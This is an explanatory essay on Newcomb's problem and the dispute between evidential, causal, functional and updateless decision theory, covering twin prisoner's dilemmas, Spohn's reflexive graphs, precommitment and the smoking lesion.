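# Functional and Updateless Decision Theory: One-Boxing Without Backward Causation, and the Universal-Prior Agent

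## What is Newcomb's problem, and why do the standard theories disagree about it?

Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are theories of how an agent should choose when the outcome depends partly on things the agent does not know. The two standard theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), give the same advice for most everyday choices. They can disagree when something in the world correlates with the agent's choice without being an effect of it, and Newcomb's problem is the best-known example. FDT and UDT recommend the same choice as EDT in Newcomb's problem, but for different reasons. A further question is whether an idealised learning agent, which starts with some probability for every computable hypothesis about its world, could follow FDT or UDT.

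The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. She put the million in box B if she forecast that the agent would one-box, and otherwise left it empty. She has made similar forecasts before and got 99% of them right. She has now gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

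| | Box B is full (she forecast one-boxing) | Box B is empty (she forecast two-boxing) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick gave no percentage for the predictor's accuracy. In comments printed in Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, he asks only for "enormous confidence" in the predictor. To close a loophole, he adds that if the predictor forecasts that you will leave your choice to a random event, she leaves the box empty. Gardner's readers had already sent in their answers, and of the first 148 letters, 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both. Most of the rest held that the conditions were impossible or contradictory, and five correspondents proposed to cheat.

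### Expected utility, and the word "if"

Both standard theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ if a) · U(oⱼ)

Here a is an act, o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, P(oⱼ if a) is the probability of outcome oⱼ if the agent does a, U(oⱼ) is the utility of that outcome, and Σⱼ means "add up over all outcomes". Yudkowsky and Soares count one dollar as one unit of utility, so the sums below are in dollars.

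The probabilities have to depend on the act. Paul Weirich's *Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail, so he should not study. His reasoning ignores the fact that studying makes him more likely to pass. There are two ways to correct this mistake, because the "if" in the formula has two readings, and EDT and CDT disagree about which one to use.

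### Evidential decision theory

EDT reads "if" as ordinary conditional probability. The probability of a state S given an act A, written P(S | A), is P(S and A) divided by P(A). In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares the theory is:

EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

P is the agent's probability distribution over the ways the world might be. OBS is her observations, x is what she has actually observed, ACT is her act, and V is the utility of the outcome. E(V | …) is the expected value of V conditional on whatever is to the right of the bar, and argmaxₐ gives the act a that makes this value largest. In Newcomb's problem she sees nothing useful before choosing, so x can be omitted.

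In words, the agent supposes she has just learned that she took one box, and asks how well off she should then expect to be. She does the same for two boxes, and picks the act that would be the better news. With a 99% predictor the sums are:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT one-boxes, by a wide margin. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure in their passage on EDT. It is a slip, and they have the correct $990,000 for the same sum when they get to FDT.)

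How good does the predictor have to be? Write p₁ for the probability that box B is full given one-boxing, and p₂ for the probability that it is full given two-boxing. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000p₁ and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p₂ + 1,000, since the two-boxer always gets the contents of box A. One-boxing comes out ahead when

p₁ − p₂ > 0.001

Suppose the predictor is right with probability q whichever way the agent chooses. Then p₁ = q and p₂ = 1 − q, the condition becomes 2q − 1 > 0.001, and EDT one-boxes whenever q is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin flip. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out this figure themselves, and Nozick commented that it assumes utility is proportional to money. An agent for whom the second half-million matters less than the first would have a different cutoff.

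The phrase "whichever way the agent chooses" matters as well, because the usual figures require a predictor who is 99% reliable about one-boxers and 99% reliable about two-boxers. Suppose 99 people in 100 take both boxes and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody. She is right 99% of the time, but box B is always empty, so p₁ and p₂ are both zero and EDT takes both boxes.

EDT can lead an agent to take both boxes in two other ways. First, if she is already sure that she will two-box, P(one-boxing) is zero, so the probability conditional on one-boxing is undefined and the formula leaves that option out. The second is Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", which supposes that the predictor works from the agent's beliefs and desires, which also produce her choice. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires then already knows what the forecast was based on, so she learns nothing more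 about the forecast from her choice. Given that knowledge, p₁ equals p₂ and EDT two-boxes. But this defence requires a lot of self-knowledge. Paul Horwich objected that someone can know what she wants and believes without knowing the mechanism that turns these into a choice, and the reconciliation of the two theories may fail if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than she does. EDT still one-boxes if the agent is unsure what she will do and cannot see in herself what the predictor saw.

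### Causal decision theory

Conditional probability can be a poor guide to action. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a rational agent may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Given that she picked up the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. So she may well do fine conditional on taking the $1, but that is no reason to take it. If there is in fact no such buyer, taking the $1 would leave her with $99 less than taking the $100.

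In CDT, "if" has this second meaning. The agent considers how probable each outcome would be if she performed the act, with everything the act does not cause held fixed. There are several ways to make this precise. Yudkowsky and Soares use Judea Pearl's general framework for causal reasoning, in which the agent's model of the world is a pair (P, G). P is a probability distribution, as before, and G is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to her act and to the prediction, from the prediction to the contents of box B, and from both the act and box B to the outcome. No path along the arrows leads from the act to box B.

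Pearl's do-operator is a kind of surgery on this model. To evaluate do(ACT = onebox), the agent sets the variable ACT to "onebox" and cuts its tie to the predisposition that would normally produce it. Then she follows the arrows out of ACT and recomputes every variable she reaches. Variables that she does not reach keep their old probabilities. The theory is then:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

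The symbols mean what they meant for EDT. The only changes are the graph G and the "do" around the act, but in Newcomb's problem they reverse the answer. The arrows out of ACT lead to the outcome and to its utility, never to the prediction or the box. So the probability that box B is full is the same number p in both calculations:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

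To a CDT agent, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever p is. Telling her that the predictor is very good does not change her choice. If she understands her own reasoning, she will expect the predictor to have foreseen it, so she will put p at about 0.01. She then values two-boxing at $11,000 and one-boxing at $10,000, and takes both boxes.

EDT and CDT disagree only about the size of the gap p₁ − p₂. Both multiply it by a million dollars and compare the result with the thousand in box A. EDT calculates the gap from what the act indicates, which gives 0.98, while CDT calculates it from what the act causes, which gives zero.

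The same result follows without Pearl's graphs. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper distinguished the two theories, worked with the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to take one box, it would be full". The agent's act has no effect on what is in the box, so the probability of that conditional equals the probability that the box is full, and two-boxing again comes out a thousand dollars ahead. Gibbard and Harper distinguished an act's value as news, which EDT maximises, from its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants, which CDT maximises. Both had been called "expected utility", but in their view only the second is genuine expected utility.

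### The dominance argument

Nozick's argument for two-boxing doesn't need any of this machinery. The predictor has already made her forecast, so the million is either in box B or it isn't. If it is, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 and taking one gets you $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 and taking one gets you nothing. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it leaves you $1,000 better off in either case. Nozick also considers a version in which box B is transparent at the back and somebody has been staring into it for a week. He sees no significant difference between that decision and the original. The onlooker knows whether the million is there, and in either case you get more by taking both boxes.

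The student who did not study used an argument of the same form, so dominance reasoning needs some restriction. A natural proposal is to use it only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. This would block the argument for two-boxing, since a full box is much more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Many of Gardner's readers made this point. Nozick had already considered the proposal in his original essay and rejected it because of cases like the following.

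In an example of Nozick's, a man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and any child of S will die of it too. The gene also brings a tendency towards a scholarly life. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, whether or not he dies young. But choosing the academic life would be evidence that S is his father, so he chooses baseball to make it less likely that he has the disease. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since the man's paternity was settled decades ago. Yet the states are not probabilistically independent of the acts here either. Nozick concluded that whether dominance applies depends on whether the acts *influence* the states. Studying influences the exam result, but choosing baseball does not influence paternity, and taking one box does not influence what the predictor did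 yesterday. The smoking lesion, a case that later writers use more often, has the same structure as the paternity case.

*Timeless Decision Theory*, a precursor to FDT, states the restricted principle in the form causal theorists accept: if you prefer A to B both given X and given not-X, and your choice cannot causally affect X, you should prefer A to B. Newcomb's problem meets these conditions.

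Nozick argued that the two-boxer fully expects to find box B empty and leave with $1,000, so she can't be accused of trying to outwit the predictor. She still thinks taking both boxes is the better choice, since taking only box B would have left her with nothing. Whether it counts against her theory that one-boxers end up richer is a separate dispute. Howard Sobel argued that even if the predictor were infallible, the one-boxer who wins the million would have done better by taking both.

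Another reply is to redraw the table with the columns "she forecast correctly" and "she forecast wrongly". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. But the first table is still accurate, and Weirich holds, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that one accurate description under which an act dominates is enough to settle the matter. A one-boxer has to explain why we shouldn't reason from the first table.

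### What a one-boxer could say

Nozick thought his parallel cases favoured taking two boxes, but he warned that whatever makes one case clear and another hard might also make the right answer different. One obvious difference is that the gene has its effects regardless of how the man will decide, whereas the predictor's forecast is *about* the agent's decision, and a good forecast has to track whatever settles that decision. Under the dominance argument, this difference is irrelevant because it is not a difference in what the act causes.

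Some of Gardner's correspondents were ready to allow backward causation if the conditions of the problem could be met. Newcomb thought a variant of the problem would raise a difficulty for them. In this variant, the predictor writes a term for a whole number on a slip of paper and puts the slip in the second box, and you receive the million only if the number is prime. Surely your choice cannot make a number prime. Nozick replied that a believer in backward causation need not claim that it does, because the choice would affect which term the predictor wrote, not which numbers are prime. This reply answers Newcomb's objection but gives no reason to believe in backward causation, and the problem as stated, with a predictor who studies the agent and then leaves, does not require any.

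The other reason for one-boxing is EDT's, that it would be good news to learn that one had taken a single box. But it would also be good news for Nozick's man to learn that he had chosen baseball, and a theory that recommends baseball for that reason is mistaken. Good news, though real, therefore seems to be the wrong sort of reason to one-box. An effect on the past would be the right sort, but there is no such effect. FDT and UDT are attempts to find a third reason that relies on neither.

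## How can a choice and an earlier prediction depend on the same thing without changing the past?

A predictor can be right about a choice before it happens because the prediction and the choice share an earlier cause. In the causal graph for Newcomb's problem, this cause is the agent's predisposition, meaning whatever about her will lead her to take one box or two. Her predisposition leads to her act. It also leads to the prediction, because the predictor has studied her, and the prediction determines the contents of box B. Yudkowsky and Soares add a node for the predictor's accuracy, so that the prediction matches the predisposition 99% of the time.

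Suppose the agent is predisposed to one-box. Then she will take one box, and there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled box B. So one-boxing and a full box nearly always go together. A falling barometer and a storm go together in the same way, because low air pressure produces both. Somebody who sees the agent take one box can infer that box B was probably full, by reasoning from the act back to the predisposition and then forward to the box. But the act doesn't influence what is in the box, because influence runs only forward along the arrows and no path of arrows leads from the act to the box.

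This explains how the predictor succeeds, but it doesn't yet give a reason to one-box. A CDT agent can accept the causal graph and still take both boxes, because the do-operator removes the arrow from her predisposition to her act.

The smoking lesion problem also has a graph of this shape. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Gibbard and Harper saw that renaming the variables turns Newcomb's problem into this one. The predisposition becomes the lesion, the prediction becomes the cancer, and taking both boxes becomes smoking. If a shared source were enough to justify one-boxing, it would also justify giving up smoking to avoid having the lesion, which is the same mistake as choosing baseball to have a different father. A one-boxer therefore has to explain what is special about a predictor.

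### The twin prisoner's dilemma

It is easier to see what might be special in a case that has no predictor at all. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must either cooperate or defect. They can't communicate, but both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Yudkowsky and Soares give these payoffs for the agent, and the twin's are the mirror image:

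| | The twin cooperates | The twin defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the numbers from Newcomb's problem. The agent gets a million if her twin cooperates, whatever she does herself, and an extra thousand if she defects. The twin's cooperation corresponds to the full box, and the agent's defection corresponds to taking box A as well. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma of this kind *is* a Newcomb problem. The twin chooses at about the same time as the agent, whereas the predictor chose earlier, but this doesn't affect the argument for two-boxing. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2012) remarks in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that the argument requires only that the prediction be causally independent of the act, and that putting the prediction in the past just makes this independence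 vivid.

Under CDT, the agent defects because her act has no effect on her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An FDT agent recognizes that she and her twin are following the same reasoning, and asks what that reasoning should conclude. She gets $1,000,000 if it leads them both to cooperate and $1,000 if it leads them both to defect, so she cooperates, purely for her own benefit.

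Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object to the causal calculation because it relies on cases that cannot occur. If the twins are identical deterministic programs with identical inputs, they must act alike, so only two of the four cells in the table are possible. CDT compares the agent's options within a column, which always pairs a possible cell with an impossible one. The argument doesn't require a perfect copy. In their version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Against an opponent who matches the agent's act 90% of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2.

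EDT would produce the same two averages by treating the agent's own act as evidence about her twin's. For her reason to differ from EDT's, an FDT agent must explain why her twin's act is more than good or bad news to her.

### Two calculators and one sum

If two calculators of different makes, on opposite sides of the globe, both work out 6288 + 1048 and one shows 7336, you can be fairly confident that the other does too, although neither display affects the other. (You can't be certain, since a cosmic ray might have hit one of the circuits.) When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. If the function had a different output, both systems would behave differently.

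Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator shows, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. Mere correlation is not subjunctive dependence. Suppose the scribe's calculator and another in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If she had bought a green one, the calculator in Tokyo would still be pink, so an FDT agent ignores the correlation between their colours.

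Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish predictors from lesions. A predictor builds a model of the agent and bases her forecast on what the model does, so the agent has, in effect, a twin inside the predictor's mind. A lesion doesn't model anyone, and whether it causes cancer doesn't depend on what the agent decides.

Two calculators can plausibly agree without a common causal source. Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, so Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. If the displays agree, the natural explanation is that both machines do the same sum correctly. We might describe this link in terms of laws of nature or mathematical structures, and Yudkowsky and Soares stay neutral about what kind of thing a function is, but the link need not be causal. Two species could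 likewise arrive independently at the same decision theory. The example doesn't show that an agent should act on this kind of agreement, because a causal theorist can accept the whole story and still insist that only the effects of a choice matter when making it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use subjunctive dependence to answer the dominance argument. The two-boxer compares taking one box with taking two while holding the prediction fixed. In their view, this is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. If the agent had taken both boxes, her decision function would have had a different output, and a competent predictor would have forecast two-boxing.

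The agent's choice doesn't change the predictor's earlier forecast, and no signal travels back from one to the other. As she weighs each option, the agent imagines a different scenario, and in the one where she takes both boxes, the predictor had already forecast that she would. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent in a deterministic world is in a similar position, since only one act will happen and she has to imagine the others to compare them. But an FDT agent has to imagine something stranger. If her decision function in fact returns "one box", she has to imagine that it returns "two boxes", which is mathematically false.

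The concept also has fuzzy edges. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares never define it strictly enough to cover every case, and suggests that B subjunctively depends on A in three situations:

- A and B are physical events and A causes B.
- A is a statement of what the agent's decision function returns and B follows from it logically.
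- A is a statement of what the function returns and B is the agent's physical act.

A predictor who runs a copy of the agent's reasoning fits the definition well, but Newcomb's predictor doesn't always work that way. In Howard Sobel's version, which Barnett quotes, the psychologist may rely on the agent's childhood, her responses to inkblots, or a gene that settles her choice. A prediction based on a gene looks more like the lesion than like the second calculator, even if it is just as accurate.

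### Spohn's causal route to one-boxing

Spohn argues for one-boxing without using functions. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976 and gave the usual explanation for why two-boxers end up poor, which is that the problem rewards irrationality. By 2012 this explanation sounded "self-pitying" to him. He now thinks CDT itself recommends one-boxing if we draw the graph properly.

His argument is easiest to follow in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours but has no lasting effects. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the money depends only on the scan, so you don't have to drink. But at noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you can foresee this tonight, it seems you can't honestly form the intention.

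Spohn replies that this puts the decision at the wrong time. If you only decide at noon, you won't drink, and you won't get the money. But the scientist asked you to decide before midnight. A decision made by then causes both the scan result and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness, so you should decide to drink. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reopen the question, so at noon you drink.

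Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. Most graphs have a node for the act but none for the decision. He adds one for the agent's whole decision state: her beliefs, her desires and the intention they lead to. Ordinary causal arrows run forward in time from this state to the act and the prediction. He calls this a *reflexive* decision graph, because in it the agent reflects on the causes of her own act. If her decision state causes the prediction, then deciding to one-box causes the box to be full, so one-boxing is consistent with CDT.

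Ellery Eells had drawn a graph with a node for the decision state, but in it some earlier factor causes both the decision state and the prediction. The decision then has no effect on the prediction, and an agent who knows her decision state takes both boxes, as in his tickle defence. Spohn illustrates the difference with two smoking cases. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and lung cancer, a person with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, it would be better not to have the desire and so not to smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem resembles the second case. He counts himself a causal decision theorist because he still advises the person with the gene to smoke.

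Spohn also explains how to remove the decision node from the reflexive graph. Removing a common cause normally leaves an arrow from its earlier effect to its later one, which here would run from the prediction to the act. But a CDT agent deletes any arrow that runs into her act, so she would go back to two-boxing. Spohn therefore stipulates that the arrow runs from the act to the prediction. This "shadow arrow", as he calls it, points backward in time but only records the common cause that the smaller graph leaves out. He defends the stipulation by arguing that if the prediction came after the act, the arrow would point forward and survive, and that the date of the prediction shouldn't matter. This isn't very convincing, because a two-boxer can agree that the date doesn't matter and remove the arrow in both cases, on the ground that the act never causes the prediction. The support for one-boxing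 therefore has to come from the reflexive graph, particularly from the claim that the decision comes before the prediction.

In the usual story, the agent first hears about the boxes when she is standing in front of them, so she seems to have made no earlier decision on which the prediction could depend. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. In the same way, you have long believed that there are no polar bears in the African wild, probably without ever having asked yourself. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The weakness is serious because, if deliberation only reveals a commitment she already had, it is hard to see how telling her to one-box counts as advice.

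Soares and Fallenstein credit Spohn and Yudkowsky with independently discovering the same insight. Both identify the choice with something that determines the physical act, but they differ on what that is. For Spohn it is a decision state, a state of mind with a date, causes and effects, and his argument requires it to exist before the prediction. FDT uses a decision function, which has no date. The predictor can work out the function's output on Monday, and the agent can work it out on Friday without having already decided on Monday. However, FDT has to reason from mathematical falsehoods, because it supposes that the function returns outputs it doesn't return. Spohn avoids this by requiring an early decision.

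The twins also fit FDT more easily, since one twin's decision state doesn't cause the other twin's act. Spohn nevertheless argues in *Dependency Equilibria* that mutual cooperation can be fully rational in a single prisoner's dilemma. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, derives one-boxing by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

Barnett stays closer to Spohn. In Barnett's theory, the agent uses the same causal graph as a CDT agent but intervenes on the node for what kind of agent she is, instead of the node for her act. Setting that node to "the kind that takes one box here" changes the prediction, the contents of the box and the act together. Barnett believes this is equivalent to Spohn's theory and easier to read. It also has the same difficulty about timing, because the agent must treat the kind of agent she was before the prediction as something she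 is now choosing.

### Binding oneself in time

A CDT agent will commit to one-boxing if she can do so early enough. Suppose that, before the predictor has studied her, she can sign a contract that forces her to take one box. Signing *causes* the predictor to forecast one-boxing. With a 99% accurate predictor, she expects to win $990,000 if she signs and $11,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $979,000 to sign. She would turn down the same contract an hour after the prediction, because signing could then only cost her the $1,000 in box A.

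*Timeless Decision Theory* uses contracts like these to separate Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. A CDT agent would gladly sign an early contract to one-box but would refuse a contract never to smoke, however early it was offered, because signing it would not make the lesion any less dangerous. So the two problems differ by CDT's own standards, even though renaming the variables turns one into the other. This answers the charge that anyone who one-boxes must also give up smoking. It does not show that an agent without a contract should one-box, since a two-boxer can reply that the contract influenced the predictor and a later free choice does not.

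An agent that can rewrite its own program can commit itself without a contract. Soares and Fallenstein consider a CDT program that will be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the program rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. Once the copy exists, CDT recommends leaving the program as it is, because rewriting one program has no causal effect on the other. It recommends this even though the programs are identical and will either both make the change or both fail to.

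Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent at time *t* would turn itself into an agent that always does what looked best by its causal reasoning at *t*. This successor does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after *t*, since it one-boxes if the predictor studies it after that time. It still takes both boxes if the predictor made her observations before *t*.

They argue that somebody could exploit this gap. In their "retro blackmail" problem, a researcher obtains an AI agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost the agent and himself $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Before he decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. If the researcher could foresee from the original code that the agent would do this, he would leave it alone. But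 a CDT agent sees his analysis of the old code as causally separate from anything it does now. If it is sure that he will blackmail it anyway, it expects the rewrite to make it lose $150 million instead of $100 million, and it would pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

Soares and Fallenstein hold that the problem also defeats a causal agent who chooses a whole policy, meaning a rule for how to respond to whatever it might observe. Barnett disagrees and argues that such an agent chooses its original source code. That code causes both the researcher's forecast and the agent's later behaviour, so a causal agent who chooses at that point will rewrite itself. Barnett's answer works if an agent can treat its original code as open to choice years after somebody wrote it, which an orthodox causal theorist will deny.

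### A good disposition and a bad act

Many two-boxers can accept everything in the last few paragraphs. They can agree that it pays to be the sort of person who takes one box, and that anyone who gets the chance should become that sort of person, but they deny that this makes taking one box rational. The forum post *Why one-box?* puts this reply as a distinction between the best decision theory to follow and the rational decision to make. The toxin puzzle shows why the distinction is tempting. Being disposed to drink would be worth $10,000, but by noon you either have the money or you don't, and drinking only makes you ill.

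James Joyce, a leading causal theorist, says that a CDT agent may well wish she had the one-boxer's options. The one-boxer typically chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while the CDT agent, who takes both boxes, typically chooses between nothing and $1,000. Joyce's view is that she picks the better of the options she has, and that it isn't her fault that the predictor rewards people for being irrational.

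Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward a bad theory. A predictor might give money only to people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to decide. They think Newcomb's problem is different because its predictor cares only about which act the agent will choose, not how the agent decides, and anyone can take one box. Joyce would answer that if the box is empty, the agent can no longer get the million by the time she chooses.

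The objection that CDT recommends abandoning CDT is harder to dismiss. Simon Burgess and Joyce accept that a rational agent may want to bind herself today against a choice that will be rational tomorrow. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve the word "rational" for a way of deciding that its user would choose to keep. The two-boxer's position is consistent, and nothing in the causal graph refutes it. But she has to hold that her theory is right about each act when she faces it, and also that, whenever she has time to prepare, she should become someone who will ignore it.

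## How does functional decision theory compute a choice?

An FDT agent compares her options by supposing, for each one in turn, that her decision function returns it. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) gives the rule in one line: choose whichever output of your decision algorithm has the best effects, counting every place where that algorithm runs. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed the theory.)

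To turn this into a calculation, the agent needs a model of the world and a way to use it to work out what would happen under each act. Yudkowsky and Soares call each resulting picture a *hypothetical*. They liken it to notes on scratch paper, since the agent uses it to decide and doesn't have to believe it. An EDT agent builds hypotheticals by conditioning on the act, and a CDT agent builds them by surgery on the variable ACT. An FDT agent also does surgery, but on a different variable.

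### The formula

For this she needs some unusual variables. Her probability distribution P covers the outputs of mathematical functions as well as physical events. One variable might stand for the answer to the two calculators' sum, with nearly all of its probability on the right number. Another stands for the output of her own decision function. Her graph G has nodes for these variables too, and its arrows show what would change if a function's output were different, along with ordinary causes and effects. Given P, G and an observation x, she proceeds as follows:

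1. Find the node in G for the output of her own decision function on the inputs P, G and x.
2. Set that node to one of the available acts.
3. Follow the arrows out of the node, recompute every variable they lead to, and leave the rest alone.
4. Work out the expected utility in the resulting hypothetical.
5. Do the same for every other act, and then perform the act with the highest figure.

Here is the formula, with CDT's above it for comparison:

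CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

FDT(P, G, x) on the left of the second line is the act the agent performs, and the underlined version on the right is the name of a node in her model.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a more general operator that takes any mathematical sentence and returns what the world would be like if it were true, but they don't know how to define one. Instead, they put the dependencies into a graph, G, and use Pearl's do-operator. The graph must be supplied before the formula can be used, and nobody yet has a general method for finding it.

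FDT appears on both sides of its own formula, and the node's name contains P and G even though the node is part of both. This apparent circularity isn't a problem, because the agent can use a variable for her function's output before she finishes the calculation and learns its value, just as you can reason about the thousandth digit of π without knowing what it is.

A model can contain a description of itself without needing infinite room for descriptions within descriptions, as Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem (1938) shows. A program can get its own full text by a trick that programmers call quining, which also works in English. Anyone who follows this instruction will print the whole instruction: *Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* The instruction contains a copy of only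 half of itself, plus a rule for rebuilding the rest.

The two formulas also treat the observation x differently. In CDT's, x stands to the right of the bar, so the agent discards every scenario in which she would have seen something else. In FDT's, x appears only in the name of the node. Picture the decision function as a table with a row for each thing the agent might observe. When she observes x she chooses the entry in row x, and she doesn't discard the scenarios in which a different row would have applied. (Yudkowsky and Soares actually prefer a version in which she chooses the whole table at once, though the difference doesn't affect any case in their paper.)

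### Newcomb's problem on the graph

An FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem is the same as a CDT agent's, except that a node for FDT(P̲, G̲) replaces the node for the agent's predisposition. This node has no x because the agent sees nothing useful before choosing. Arrows run from it to her act and to the prediction.

She first sets the node to "one box". Following the arrows, she finds that she will certainly one-box and that the predictor has a 99% chance of having foreseen this, so box B is full with probability 0.99. She then sets the node to "two boxes", and the probability that box B is full drops to 0.01.

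One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so she takes one box. EDT gives the same figures, but the FDT agent reasons only forward from the decision function that produces her act, not backward from the act. The results agree here because everything that correlates with her act, apart from the act's own effects, depends on her decision function.

Even in this case, the two theories differ in practice. An EDT agent who is certain in advance that she will two-box cannot evaluate one-boxing. An FDT agent with the same certainty still can, because her surgery overrides whatever probability the node had before.

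### If the box is surely full, why not take both?

An FDT agent who understands her own theory knows that she will take one box, so she is 99% sure that box B is full. Shouldn't she then take both boxes and collect the extra thousand?

Yudkowsky and Soares say no. To assess two-boxing, she has to suppose that her function returns "two boxes", and in that hypothetical the predictor probably foresaw it and left the box empty. Her confidence that the box is full depends on her function returning "one box", so she can't keep it when she supposes that the function returns something else. They compare this to supposing that Fermat's last theorem is false. The rest of mathematics couldn't stay the same, because elliptic curves would have to have different properties too.

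This is a good answer to the charge that FDT undermines itself, since the agent's certainty that she will one-box gives her no reason to switch. But a two-boxer can still object that the box is very probably full, and ask why the agent should give up $1,000 because of a hypothetical in which it is empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every way of building hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance. Two-boxing dominates if you hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause, but not if you hold fixed the dependence of the prediction on the decision function. And if one act "dominates" another whenever its conditional expectation is higher, then refusing to smoke dominates smoking in the lesion problem, which no causal theorist will accept. So a two-boxer who appeals to dominance has already assumed CDT's hypotheticals. That seems right, but it also leaves FDT without an argument from dominance.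 Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare how much utility each theory's followers collect, a test that Joyce and other two-boxers have never accepted.

### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares use figures that match those in Newcomb's problem. People with the lesion love smoking, and 99% of them get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She can't tell whether she has the lesion.

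A simple EDT agent refrains from smoking. In the model, smokers have the lesion and non-smokers don't, so she values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, the same values as one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent smokes because smoking doesn't cause cancer in this problem.

The FDT agent can't reuse her Newcomb graph, because the lesion's effects don't depend on a model of her decision. The lesion changes what people want, so Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent two possible utility functions. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. Her utility function is an input to FDT, so the new graph has two nodes for FDT's output, one for each function. The lesion determines which node controls her body, but neither node has an arrow to the lesion or the cancer.

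Suppose she does in fact have the lesion, without knowing it, and puts the probability that she has it at p. She sets the node for the smoking-lover's function and gets these values:

| | She has the lesion (probability p) | She doesn't have it (probability 1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The function returns "smoke" | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| The function returns "refrain" | $10,000 | $990,000 |

The $10,000 is the value of a 1% chance of surviving, and the $990,000 is the value of a 99% chance. In the right-hand column her answer makes no difference, because a different function would control her body. (The table assumes that this other function refrains. If it might smoke, both figures in the column go up by the same amount.) Smoking is therefore worth p × $1,000 more than refraining, so she smokes. If p is 0.2, for example, smoking is worth $794,200 and refraining $794,000.

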